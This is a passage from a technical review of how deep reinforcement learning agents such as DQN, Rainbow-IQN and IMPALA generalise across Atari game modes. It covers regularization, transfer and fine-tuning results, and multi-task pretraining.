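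But an agent with some general skill might also fail at level 5 of H.E.R.O. The game gets harder as it goes on, and the agents trained on the default game usually got stuck at level 3 or 4, before reaching the level where mode 1 starts. Agents trained from scratch in m1d0 also struggled. They averaged 1,425 points with a standard deviation of 1,755, so some runs learned to play from level 5 and others hardly did. The H.E.R.O. scores therefore fit two explanations about equally well: the default-game agents memorised a route, or they learned general skills but not enough to play level 5.

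Distinguishing the two would require changing the layout of the caves without making them harder, for example by mirroring levels 1 to 3, and testing whether agents that clear the originals also clear the altered ones. H.E.R.O.'s cartridge modes cannot provide this test because they change only the starting level.

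## Training with dropout and L2 regularization, then testing on other modes

If DQN scores badly on new flavours because it overfits to the default one, regularization should help. Farebrother and colleagues tested this by training agents on the default flavour with dropout and L2 regularization, again for 50 million frames, and then repeating their zero-shot test.

### The modified loss

L2 regularization adds one term to the DQN loss:

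$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The target y is the same as before, and the penalty covers all the weights in the network. A made-up example shows how much the choice of λ matters. Suppose each of the 1.7 million weights has a size of 0.02, so that their squares sum to 680. The penalty is then 0.034 with λ = 0.0001 and 3.4 with λ = 0.01. The correct Q-values in Freeway are around 2, so a network that outputs zero for every screen has a squared error of about 4. With λ = 0.01, a network with these weights would therefore have almost as high a loss as one that learned nothing, even if its predictions were perfect.

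Farebrother and colleagues applied dropout to the three convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, which is every layer except the one that outputs the Q-values. The dropout rate in the fully connected layer was twice the rate in the convolutional layers. At a rate of 0.1, each training step switches off about 51 of the fully connected layer's 512 units.

### Choosing the settings on Freeway

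The researchers searched for good settings only on Freeway. They tried five values of λ, from 0.01 down to 0.000001 by factors of ten, and five pairs of dropout rates, from 0.05 and 0.1 up to 0.25 and 0.5. They tested each method alone and in every combination with the other, for a total of 35 settings with five runs each. The agents trained on the default flavour, and the researchers also tested them on m1d0, which has denser traffic with trucks, and on m4d0, where the default cars change speed.

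Large values of λ hurt the agents' training on the default flavour. High dropout rates made their scores stop rising, possibly because switching off half the units in a layer adds noise to every output. That noise could easily exceed the 1% difference between the Q-values of going up and waiting.

L2 regularization alone raised scores in m1d0 but hardly changed them in m4d0. Adding a little dropout made training steadier. Farebrother and colleagues chose λ = 0.0001 with dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.1 because this combination gave a good balance between scores on the default flavour and on the other two. They then used the same settings for all four games.

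### Scores on the nine test flavours

The table compares the regularized agents with the unregularized ones. Standard deviations across five runs are in brackets. The fourth column shows the result of the same rough check for luck as before, and values between −2.8 and 2.8 are weak evidence of a difference.

| Flavour | No regularization | Dropout and L2 | Difference / standard error | One button |
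|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 (0.2) | 5.8 (3.5) | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 (0.1) | 4.4 (2.3) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 (1.0) | 20.6 (0.7) | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| H.E.R.O. m1d0 | 82.1 (89.3) | 116.8 (76.0) | 0.7 | 76 |
| H.E.R.O. m2d0 | 33.9 (38.7) | 30.0 (36.7) | −0.2 | 12 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 (11.1) | 31.0 (8.6) | −2.0 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 258.9 (88.3) | 456.0 (221.4) | 1.8 | 193 |
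| Space Invaders m1d1 | 140.4 (61.4) | 146.0 (84.5) | 0.1 | 181 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 179.0 (75.1) | 290.0 (257.8) | 0.9 | 175 |

The average score rose in seven flavours and fell in two, but only the three Freeway gains are clearly larger than chance. The biggest gain in points was in Space Invaders m1d0, with a standard deviation of 221. Some of those five agents probably handled the moving shields well while others did no better than before, so another five could give a quite different average. In the same game with a wider cannon (m1d1), regularization made almost no difference, and the agents still scored below the single-action baseline.

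With regularization, the Freeway mode 1 scores also no longer fell late in training, but kept rising through most of the 50 million frames. Farebrother and colleagues take this as support for their view that the fall without regularization was overfitting.

"Generalization and Regularization in DQN" concludes that regularization alone does not seem to be enough for DQN to generalise across flavours, and that training from scratch on a new flavour is still generally better. The paper reports that regularization helps mainly when the agents go on to train on the new flavour.

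### The cost on the default game

The regularized agents were worse at games they had trained on. After 50 million frames, they averaged 34.1 in default Breakout, compared with 72.5 for the unregularized agents, and 6,506 in H.E.R.O., compared with 9,034. Farebrother and colleagues point to dropout slowing training, and they accept the lower scores because they are interested in agents that give up some skill at one task to adapt better to later ones.

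In Breakout, whether regularization helped depends on how one measures generalization. The unregularized agents dropped 29 points between the default flavour and the invisible wall of m12d0, keeping 60% of their score, while the regularized agents dropped only 3 points and kept 91%. Regularization therefore greatly reduced the gap between training and test scores, but the regularized agents scored lower on both flavours. They may have been at an earlier stage of learning the game. Testing this would require comparing them with unregularized agents stopped when they reached the same score on the default flavour, 34 points.

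### Whether the Freeway gains show better generalization

Only Freeway shows clear gains, and two things weaken those gains as evidence. Farebrother and colleagues discuss neither, so both are inferences from their tables and description of the search.

In mode 1, the regularized agents scored 5.8 in m1d0 and 4.4 in m1d1, while an agent that only holds the joystick up scores 5.0 and 4.2. Those differences are well within the noise. Farebrother and colleagues note that the regularized agents beat agents trained from scratch in these two flavours, but the from-scratch agents had not beaten the held joystick either. With regularization, the agents no longer did worse than a fixed action, but that does not show that they had learned to get through denser traffic.

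Regularization may have preserved the agents' crude habit of going up. Smaller weights limit how much the network's outputs can change on an unfamiliar screen, so the network is less likely to wrongly rate waiting as the best action. This would also explain why L2 regularization helped in m1d0 but hardly at all in m4d0, where the vehicles look familiar and the agents lacked timing.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, makes a similar point about Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates. He argues that a gap between training and test scores means little without the score of random play on the same levels. In Heist, one of his eight test games, agents averaged 2.88 on new levels and random play averaged 3.15. In Miner, another of the eight, agents that always took their most probable action scored below random play in all six runs, but the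 same networks scored five times as much as random play when they picked actions in proportion to their probabilities. So a trained agent can do worse than a trivial one just because it always takes an action it only slightly prefers, which may be what happened to the unregularized DQN agents in Freeway.

The second weakness is that the researchers chose the settings by looking at m1d0 and m4d0, then reported scores on both as test results. In supervised learning, this would count as tuning on the test set. The third flavour, m1d1, has the same traffic as m1d0, so it is hardly an independent check. Some of the gain may be luck if the reported scores come from the runs that guided the choice. A five-run average in m1d0 has a standard error of about 1.6 crossings, so the highest of 35 equally good settings would score roughly 3 crossings above its true value. The actual bias is probably smaller,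 because the researchers also considered training scores and many of the 35 settings were plainly bad.

The gain in m4d0 holds up better against both objections. The regularized agents made 20.6 crossings, far more than the held joystick's 7.5, and the runs differed so little that luck in choosing the settings can't account for a rise of nearly five. This is the best evidence in the study that regularization improved zero-shot play, though the agents still made about nine fewer crossings than those trained from scratch.

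The other three games are a clean test because nobody used them to choose the settings. None of their six flavours shows a clear gain, though with five runs and such large spreads, a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Later papers vary in how carefully they summarise the result. *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the combination improved zero-shot generalization on variants of the training game. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) write in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* that it is sometimes beneficial, which fits these results better.

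### The CoinRun result and later evidence

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) found stronger support for regularization with a different kind of test in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past obstacles to a coin at the far end. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on 500 levels and test them on others from the same generator. They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps, but doubled this to 512 million for agents with dropout, which learned more slowly.

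Dropout and L2 regularization both clearly narrowed the gap between training and test levels, and L2 regularization narrowed it more. The best L2 weight was 0.0001, the value chosen on Freeway, and the best dropout rate was 0.1. Combining L2 regularization with altered images and batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network) was only slightly better than using any one of the three. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these methods.

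When an agent trains on 500 CoinRun levels, a feature that is useful in only one of them reduces the average error very little, so a penalty on weights tends to remove it and keep the features the levels share. But an agent trained on the default flavour of Freeway sees the same traffic in every game, so a penalty that favours small weights doesn't favour a general skill at dodging cars over habits that fit that particular traffic.

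Later results for L2 regularization have been mixed. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, tested it on unseen levels of six Procgen games. It helped in some, such as Starpilot, but less consistently than their method, which trains the agent on blends of screens from different levels.

Liu and colleagues tested whether regularization helps even when the training and test tasks are the same, using four algorithms on nine simulated robot-control tasks. L2 regularization improved the final score in 53% of the algorithm-task combinations and never hurt it, provided they tuned its strength and applied it only to the network that chooses actions. Applying it to the network that estimates values, the only kind DQN has, usually didn't help.

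*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) also found no benefit from L2 regularization on a sample of Atari games. The researchers added penalties of various strengths to C51, a successor of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns instead of one average. They remarked that deep reinforcement learning agents tend not to gain from L2 regularization. The scores came from the games the agents trained on, so they don't show whether the penalty would help on a new flavour.

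Besides preventing overfitting, L2 regularization may reduce plasticity loss, the partial loss of a network's ability to learn that can occur after long training on changing data. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents through ten rounds of changing grid mazes and found that L2 regularization reduced this loss. This effect would matter more for an agent that continues training on a new flavour than for one tested with frozen weights.

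Later evidence on dropout is mostly negative unless researchers control where the noise enters. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) returned to CoinRun in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* and found that adding dropout to agents that already used L2 regularization and altered images lowered their scores on new levels. They suggest this happens because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. A noisy network in supervised learning makes a worse guess about one example, but in a game it can make a bad move that ends the episode early, so the agent never sees what would have followed. Noise in the value estimates also makes the training signal less reliable. Igl and colleagues reduced the harm by switching the noise off while the agent plays and when it estimates values, but on CoinRun the agents with dropout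 still did not beat those without it.

The most recent test is more favourable to dropout. Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026), in *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, used 10% dropout on six Procgen games and nine default Atari games, including Freeway and Space Invaders. With ordinary training, agents with dropout generally did worse than those without it, and their scores fluctuated more. The researchers then turned dropout on for part of each training round and off for the rest, without adding training time. Agents trained this way beat those without dropout, including on 500 Procgen levels they had never seen. The difference between training and test levels was small to begin with, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better generalization and how much from better learning overall.

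These follow-up studies used generated levels, default games or simulated robots. They support the 2018 finding that mild regularization can help an agent on unseen levels, and they give reasons to expect dropout to slow training, as it did in Breakout. None repeated the test on Atari's alternate flavours with settings chosen on one game and tried on another.

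## All 72 variants of three games, tested with a stronger agent

Farebrother and colleagues tested 13 flavours with an agent design from 2015, and other flavours or a better agent might have given a different answer. Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind addressed both possibilities in 2022. They trained Rainbow-IQN, a successor of DQN, on each flavour of Space Invaders (32), Breakout (24) and Freeway (16), then ran zero-shot tests between flavours. Finally, they fine-tuned the default-trained agents on the other flavours, without dropout or L2 regularization.

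### How Rainbow-IQN differs from DQN

Toromanoff and colleagues built Rainbow-IQN in 2019 by combining Rainbow with a newer way of predicting returns. It is still a Q-learning agent with a replay buffer, a target network and epsilon-greedy actions. Rusu and colleagues used a version that leaves out two of Rainbow's six additions and differs from DQN in four ways.

Two of the changes affect the target. DQN's target contains one real reward and then an estimate, while Rainbow-IQN's contains three real rewards before the estimate:

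$$y = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \gamma^3 Q(s_{t+3}, b^*;\theta^-), \qquad b^* = \arg\max_b Q(s_{t+3}, b;\theta)$$

In Freeway, credit for a crossing therefore moves back three decisions per update instead of one. The current weights θ select the action b*, and the older copy θ⁻ estimates its value. DQN uses the older copy for both, so if that copy overestimates an action's value, DQN tends to select that action and use the inflated value in the target.

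The third change is to the replay buffer, which returns steps with large prediction errors more often than others.

The last change is the "IQN" part, short for implicit quantile network. Suppose a player in some situation earns 10 more points half the time and nothing the other half. DQN learns the average, 5. An implicit quantile network takes an extra input τ between 0 and 1 and learns the return at that point of the distribution, so it would output 0 for τ = 0.25 and 10 for τ = 0.75. To choose an action, the agent averages the outputs for 64 random values of τ. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents this method for representing the whole distribution of returns.

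These changes make the agent learn its training game better, and none of them is aimed at transfer. On the default flavours, Rainbow-IQN scored 2,168 in Space Invaders and 265 in Breakout, compared with 699 and 72.5 for the 2018 DQN agents, although its network has about a third as many weights.

### Training runs and how the two studies count steps

For each flavour, Rusu and colleagues tried 32 settings of the learning rate, batch size, update frequency and target-network interval, with two random seeds each. That makes 64 agents per flavour and 4,608 in total. Each trained for 200 million steps, which adds up to about 490 years of play at normal speed across all the agents. They report the average score of the best three agents for each flavour and call these the flavour's experts. A normalised score of 50% on a flavour means half of what its experts scored.

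They searched this widely so that a low score would reflect the flavour and not a badly chosen setting. But picking the best three also favours lucky runs. If all 64 agents were equally good and differed only by chance, the best three would still average about two standard deviations above the rest. Farebrother and colleagues averaged all five of their runs, including the failures. The experts' 25.8 crossings in Freeway m1d0 show that some Rainbow-IQN agents learn the flavour, but not that a typical one does. Rusu and colleagues accept this risk of bias and say they reported only the top three because of the cost of computing.

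Rusu and colleagues give their frame skip as four environment steps, so one environment step is one emulator frame, the unit used in 2018. Their 10 million steps of fine-tuning contain 2.5 million decisions, compared with 2 million in the same number of frames in the 2018 experiments, which had a frame skip of 5. They also trained longer on the default flavour beforehand, for 200 million frames compared with 50 million in 2018.

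### Zero-shot results

The table gives each game's median normalised score over all flavours except the default, calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix.

| Game | New flavours | Default experts, zero-shot | New agents after 10 million frames | Default experts after 10 million frames of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 31 | 9% | 16% | 64% |
| Breakout | 23 | 58% | 38% | 100% |
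| Freeway | 15 | 3% | 27% | 57% |

In Space Invaders and Freeway, agents trained for 200 million frames on the default flavour typically performed worse on a new flavour than agents trained on that flavour from random weights for 10 million frames.

Freeway shows most clearly which changes matter. With denser traffic (m1d0), the default experts made 0.37 crossings, compared with 25.83 for that flavour's own experts. With the default traffic at randomly changing speeds (m4d0), they made 18.30, compared with 33.30. The difficulty switch, which makes the penalty for a collision harsher, had almost no effect when it was the only change (33.06 compared with 33.08), because the default experts were almost never hit.

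In Breakout, experts trained on the default flavour scored 22 on the flavour with invisible bricks, where experts trained on that flavour scored 247. The score of 22 appears under mode 3 in the paper's main score list, which numbers the Breakout modes consecutively, and under mode 12 in the table of transfers between flavours, which uses the ALE's numbers.

Breakout's median of 58% is inflated by timed Breakout, where the flavours' own experts learned badly, and by Breakthru, where points come easily. In timed Breakout, the default experts got up to 192% of the score of a flavour's own experts. In m16d0, for example, the default experts scored 117 and the flavour's own experts only 72. The ball and paddle move by the same rules as in the default game, and Rusu and colleagues call these low scores the most surprising of their expert results. In the Breakthru flavour m32d0, the default experts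 got 82%, but new agents got 53% after only 10 million frames.

### Did a stronger agent transfer better than DQN?

Seven new flavours appear in both studies. The table gives raw zero-shot scores, with the percentage of the from-scratch score in brackets.

| Flavour | DQN, 2018 | Rainbow-IQN, 2022 | One button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 (4%) | 0.4 (1%) | 5.0 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 (none) | 0.2 (1%) | 4.2 |
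| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 (53%) | 18.3 (55%) | 7.5 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 (64%) | 22.0 (9%) | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 258.9 (34%) | 427.3 (26%) | 193 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 140.4 (20%) | 131.9 (11%) | 181 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 179.0 (35%) | 147.6 (17%) | 175 |

Rainbow-IQN scored about three times as much as DQN on default Space Invaders and Breakout, but little of that advantage carried over to the other flavours. It did better than DQN with moving shields, slightly better with changing traffic speeds, and worse with invisible bricks. In four of the seven flavours it scored below the single-action baseline that Farebrother and colleagues measured. The percentages dropped partly because the from-scratch scores were higher, since the 2022 experts had four times as much training and were the best of 64. The raw scores, which this doesn't affect, show no general improvement.

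Rusu and colleagues nevertheless describe "a surprising amount of positive zero-shot transfer" and credit the ability of deep networks to generalise, whereas Farebrother and colleagues had concluded that DQN generalises poorly. The two teams started from different expectations. In 2018, Farebrother and colleagues looked at how far an agent falls short of one trained on the new flavour, given that a person could use much the same strategy on both flavours. In 2022, Rusu and colleagues stressed that nothing guarantees sensible outputs from a network on screens it has never seen, so they counted any useful score in its favour. They also say that in most cases the default experts did worse than a flavour's own experts and were generally far from optimal.

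The 2022 scores support the 2018 conclusion for Space Invaders and Freeway, with every flavour included and a better agent. The Breakout results are more mixed. Even without the timed and Breakthru flavours, the default experts kept half to two thirds of the experts' score when the only change was that the player could steer or catch the ball.

### Analysis of variance and interactions

The cartridge designers combined a few changes in every possible way, so Rusu and colleagues could test how much each change matters and whether the changes act independently. They used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation in a set of scores into parts due to each factor, combinations of factors, and chance.

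The wider cannon (difficulty 1) and the moving shields in Space Invaders make a small example. These are the default experts' zero-shot scores, with normalised scores in brackets:

| | Normal cannon | Wider cannon |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shields | 2,168 (100%) | 106 (5.5%) |
| Moving shields | 427 (25.8%) | 132 (10.9%) |

Moving shields alone lowered the agents' score by 1,741 points, and the wider cannon alone lowered it by 2,062. If these losses added up, both changes together would leave 2,168 − 1,741 − 2,062 = −1,635 points. Multiplying seems more sensible. If one change leaves 25.8% and the other leaves 5.5%, both should leave 0.258 × 0.055 ≈ 1.4%. The actual figure is 10.9%. When the effect of one change depends on whether another is present, statisticians call it an interaction. ANOVA measures interactions as departures from the sum of the separate effects.

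To judge whether a factor's effect is larger than chance, ANOVA compares two kinds of variation in a ratio called F:

$$F = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}} / df_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{residual}} / df_{\text{residual}}}$$

Averaged over all 16 modes, the default experts scored 389 with the normal cannon and 67 with the wider one. For cannon width, Rusu and colleagues report a sum of squared differences (SS) of 1.66 million with one degree of freedom (df), the number of independent comparisons behind the sum. The residual, which is the variation among the three agents tested on the same flavour, has an SS of 333,000 with 64 df. F is the ratio of the two SS/df values, (1,660,000 / 1) / (333,000 / 64) ≈ 319. A factor with no effect would give an F of about 1.

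All the design changes in the three games had a statistically significant effect on zero-shot scores, except zigzagging bombs in Space Invaders. Interactions between the changes were also significant in every game. A calculation from the averages for the 32 Space Invaders flavours attributes about 43% of the variation to the five changes acting separately and the other 57% to interactions.

Rusu and colleagues take the interactions as a sign that the flavours are distinct tasks. In Space Invaders, part of the effect has a simpler explanation, which is that scores were already near a floor. Toromanoff and colleagues measured 136 points for random play on the default flavour. The wider cannon alone cut the default experts' score to 106, so moving the shields as well could lower it only slightly further. Scores that hit a floor produce large interactions whether or not the changes affect each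 other in the game.

In Freeway, the difficulty switch and random traffic speeds interact in a way that a floor effect can't explain. The switch alone doesn't lower the agent's score in the default traffic, and random speeds alone leave 55% of it. If the two effects were independent, both changes together would also leave 55%, but they leave 39%. The switch's harsher penalty starts to matter once the traffic is unfamiliar enough for the chicken to get hit.

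The same analysis of the experts' own scores shows that the changes also affect how well an agent learns a flavour from scratch, except for Freeway's difficulty switch, which had no significant effect. The order of difficulty for Rainbow-IQN differs from the one the designers intended for people. With constant speeds, the experts made about 33 crossings in Freeway's thickest traffic, as many as on the default, but only 26 or 27 at the two traffic levels in between.

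These tests probably overstate the significance of the effects. ANOVA assumes that the three scores for each flavour are independent samples, but they come from the best three of 64 agents, whose scores will be closer together than those of three random agents. That makes the residual too small and F too large. An F of 319 would remain significant after a large correction, but a borderline result might not. Rusu and colleagues also found that the errors were not quite normally distributed, and they advise relying only on the strongest effects.

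### Fine-tuning without dropout or L2 regularization

Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned the default experts on each of the other flavours for 10 million frames, a twentieth of what that flavour's own experts had. They compared these agents with new ones trained from random weights for the same number of frames. The fine-tuned agents scored higher in 67 of the 69 flavours. This is the most solid result in the paper, because both groups had the same amount of new data and the comparison does not depend on the experts' scores.

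In Freeway m1d0, the fine-tuned agents improved from 0.37 crossings to 23.55, while the new agents reached only 5.94. In 2018, Farebrother and colleagues got 2.9 crossings from DQN agents after 10 million frames of fine-tuning without regularization, and 20.2 with it. Rainbow-IQN without dropout or L2 regularization did slightly better than the regularized DQN and far better than the unregularized one.

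These results don't show that regularization is unnecessary, because the 2022 agents had a better learning algorithm and four times as much training on the default. Rusu and colleagues also ran 36 agents per flavour for fine-tuning (18 settings, two seeds each) and reported the best three, so the settings were chosen on the flavour being tested. Someone repeating this on a new flavour would use 360 million frames to get the reported 10-million-frame result. Rusu and colleagues also restrained the weights somewhat by limiting the size of each update and trying unusually small learning rates, and they share the view that networks closer to their random starting weights may transfer better. They didn't test dropout or L2 regularization, so their experiments can't show whether either would have helped Rainbow-IQN too.

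Fine-tuned agents scored 0.00 in Freeway m2d1, which combines even denser traffic with the harsher penalty, while new agents scored 0.74 and the flavour's experts 27.34. A likely cause is that the fine-tuned agents had no reward to learn from. The default experts never crossed the road there, and before learning starts each agent fills its replay buffer with 500,000 random decisions, which would almost never include a crossing. But fine-tuning worked in m1d1 and m3d1, which have the same penalty, so this is only a guess.

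Fine-tuning also helped less when a change hid information. In Breakout with invisible bricks, it raised the score from 22 to 70, only 28% of the experts' score.

As a control, Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned the default Space Invaders experts on the same default game. Their score rose surprisingly far, from 2,168 to 33,090, after 10 million more frames of a game they had already played for 200 million. The same control raised scores much less in the other two games, from 265 to 342 in Breakout and from 33.1 to 33.4 in Freeway.

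The Space Invaders experts therefore scored far below the best Rainbow-IQN can reach. Rusu and colleagues consider their default scores largely in line with other implementations of IQN, but Toromanoff and colleagues reported 3,365 for their Rainbow-IQN agent after 100 million frames and 10,110 after 200 million. Scores in this game can evidently climb very fast late in training, perhaps because an agent that survives one wave of aliens gets another wave to shoot at. The fine-tuning runs also allowed larger updates and a finer choice of learning rates than the original training, which may have helped the agents improve after they had got stuck.

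This makes the percentages for Space Invaders hard to interpret. With moving shields, the fine-tuned agents scored 8,950, or 540% of the experts' score. Some of that score comes from transfer, since new agents got 245 in the same number of frames, but some may come from a general improvement that would also have raised scores on the default. The experts on the other 31 flavours may have been undertrained too, and if so, the median of 64% after fine-tuning overstates how close the agents came to good play.

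### Transfer between every pair of flavours

An agent can learn a hard flavour without starting from the default. Rusu and colleagues tested each flavour's experts on every other flavour of the same game and put the results in a table called a transfer matrix.

Transfer often works much better in one direction than in the other. In Space Invaders, experts for moving shields kept 57% on the default, while default experts kept 26% with moving shields. In Freeway, experts for the denser traffic of m1d0 made 16.2 crossings on the default, or 49%, while default experts got 1% on m1d0. Training on the harder flavour seems to help, although 16.2 is less than the 23 crossings an agent makes on the default by holding the joystick up.

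In Breakout, experts trained with invisible bricks scored 3.4 points on the default game, where default experts score 265. The rules are the same and the player can see more, so a person would find the default easier. Difficulty therefore can't explain the failure, and the most plausible cause is that the network had rarely or never seen a full wall of bricks.

In the matrix, the experts for six Space Invaders flavours and three Freeway flavours (m0d0, m3d0 and m7d0) each have results only on their own flavour. The six Space Invaders experts also have suspiciously round scores, such as 2,250.00 and 1,250.00. The scores of the Freeway m3d0 and m7d0 experts, 32.97 and 28.74, exactly match those of the m3d1 and m7d1 experts on m3d0 and m7d0, respectively. These eight from-scratch scores look like substitutes for missing measurements. They affect the percentages for a few flavours, including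 Space Invaders m9d0 in the comparison with DQN, but not the raw zero-shot scores.

The zero-shot scores for Freeway's default experts in the main score list almost exactly match those of the m0d1 experts in the matrix, so they may come from agents trained with the harsher penalty. If so, the good score with only the difficulty switch changed is not evidence of transfer.

Rusu and colleagues used the matrix to compare ways of choosing which expert should play a new flavour:

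- The default expert was often not the best choice, especially for flavours with many changes. With all five changes in Space Invaders, it got 2.6%, while the expert for the flavour with every change except zigzagging bombs got 43%.
- Picking a random expert for each game was worse than using the default expert in Breakout.
- Picking at random among the three best experts for the flavour gave a median above 40% in all three games and beat the default expert in each.

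The third method uses the test results to choose experts. In practice, an agent would first have to try the available experts on the new flavour, which uses up some of the play that transfer is supposed to save. The method also benefits from near-duplicates. In Freeway, every flavour has a twin that differs only in the difficulty switch, and experts usually transfer to the twin almost perfectly. For m1d0, the three best sources get 103%, 19% and 17%, so the average of 46% comes mostly from the twin. The Freeway results suggest that a library of experts would be much less useful for a flavour with no twin among those already learned.

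## Learning several modes, at once or one after another

In the experiments so far, agents learned one flavour and then moved to another. An agent can also train on many flavours at once before moving to a new one, or learn a series of modes one after another and then return to the early ones.

### Practising many flavours together

In *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained IMPALA agents on several flavours of one Atari game at once, then fine-tuned them on the flavours they had left out. IMPALA is an actor-critic method. DQN's network outputs Q-values, while an actor-critic network outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (an estimate of the return from the current situation). Training makes an action more probable in similar situations if it leads to a higher return than the predicted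 value, and less probable if the return is lower.

IMPALA runs many copies of the agent, called actors, in parallel. They send their play to a central learner, which updates the network and sends back new weights. By the time some play arrives, the learner's network has already changed, so the actors' choices no longer quite match the current policy. The learner corrects for this delay by giving each step a weight:

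$$\rho_t = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)$$

Here μ is the probability with which the actor chose its action, and π is the probability the current policy gives that action. If an actor pressed fire with probability 0.8 and the current policy would press it with probability 0.4, the step gets half weight.

Since each actor can play a different game, one network can learn many games at once. In *IMPALA* (2018), researchers trained a single agent on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. Its median score was 59.7% of the human level, about the same as an older baseline that trained a separate agent for each game. But training on several Atari games often makes an agent worse at some of them. Taiga and colleagues used flavours of a single game to limit this interference.

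Agents that pretrained on more flavours generalised better to unseen ones, even though the total amount of pretraining data was fixed and they therefore had less practice on each flavour. With a budget of 1 billion frames, for example, an agent would get 200 million frames on each of 5 flavours but only 50 million on each of 20.

As in CoinRun, the likely reason is that a habit suited to only one flavour adds little reward when that flavour is one of 20.

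### How new the unseen flavours were

In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) followed the same multi-task method and trained IMPALA agents on 63 of the 66 flavours of Asteroids and 29 of the 32 flavours of Space Invaders. The simplest explanation for leaving out three flavours of each game is that the method keeps them for testing, although the study reports no scores on unseen flavours.

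If so, the test is easier than the 2018 test of DQN. The 32 flavours of Space Invaders combine five on-off changes, so any particular setting of three changes appears in four flavours. Holding out three flavours therefore leaves at least one training example of every three-way combination. Each held-out flavour also differs by a single change from at least three flavours the agent trained on.

An agent that does well on an unseen flavour made up of changes it saw in training has shown that it can combine those changes. The DQN agents that failed in Freeway's mode 1, by contrast, had never seen a truck. Pretraining on many flavours makes the unseen ones less unfamiliar. That may be what a designer wants in practice, but it doesn't show that the agent could handle a change missing from all of its training.

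### What remains after 200 million frames of fine-tuning

Taiga and colleagues also found that the benefit of pretraining on more flavours can last through 200 million frames of fine-tuning, which is as long as a standard training run on one Atari game and 20 times as long as the fine-tuning by Rusu and colleagues. If the extra flavours only sped up learning, the benefit would probably have faded by then.

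In a 2022 workshop version of the paper, they wrote that the advantage could be larger after fine-tuning than in a zero-shot test, and suggested that scores after fine-tuning may be the better measure of generalization. In the conference version, they wrote only that the advantage can still be present after fine-tuning. The stronger claim is plausible because a network may have learned useful features, such as where the vehicles are, while its last layer still ranks the actions wrongly on a new flavour. Fine-tuning can correct the ranking quickly, and the scores then reflect the useful features.

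Pretraining on many flavours takes a lot of play, though. The 2024 agents by Farebrother and colleagues trained for 15 billion frames, or almost eight years at normal speed. That is about 240 million frames per flavour in Asteroids and 520 million in Space Invaders, more than the 200 million commonly used to train a separate agent for each task. If only one new flavour is needed, training on it directly is better. Pretraining makes sense if new flavours keep arriving or if a single network has to play them all.

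### Bigger networks and a different loss

Most Atari agents use small networks like DQN's. Taiga and colleagues found that larger policy and value networks became critical to good performance as agents were pretrained on more flavours. Farebrother and colleagues' 2024 study shows that a larger network alone is not enough. They compared networks ranging from fewer than 2 million weights to ResNet-101, an image-recognition design with 44 million, and ran each five times.

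When the value estimate was trained with the usual squared error loss, Asteroids scores fell significantly for networks larger than ResNet-18, one of the smaller ResNets. These larger networks learned for about 1.3 billion frames and then got worse. With the HL-Gauss loss, scores kept rising slightly with network size. In Space Invaders, HL-Gauss did better than squared error at every size.

HL-Gauss turns the prediction of a value into a classification problem. The method divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. Its estimate of the value is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities. For the training target, the method places a bell curve on the target value and gives each bin the area of the curve that falls inside it. Suppose the bins are 1 wide and the target is 3.5. With the standard width for the curve,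 three quarters of a bin, the bin from 3 to 4 gets about 50%, its neighbours get 23% each, and the next two get 2% each. The loss then compares the two sets of probabilities:

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log \hat{p}_i$$

where p_i is the target probability of bin i and p̂_i is the network's. Under squared error, a target that is wrong by 10 pulls on the network ten times as hard as one that is wrong by 1. HL-Gauss limits the pull, which helps because the targets in reinforcement learning come from the network's own imperfect estimates. With the largest network, HL-Gauss gave 1.8 to 2.1 times the squared-error score across the multi-task and multi-game Atari experiments.

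These scores come from flavours in the training set, so they show that a large network can learn dozens of flavours together with a suitable loss, but not that a larger network generalises better to a new flavour. The evidence for better generalisation is Taiga and colleagues' finding.

### Pretraining on other games

An agent can also prepare for a new mode by learning other games. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) trained one Q-network only on recorded play from many Atari games, then fine-tuned it by letting it play a new game mode. The network learned far better than one that started from random weights, and it also beat a DQN agent trained on one game with 16 times as much data.

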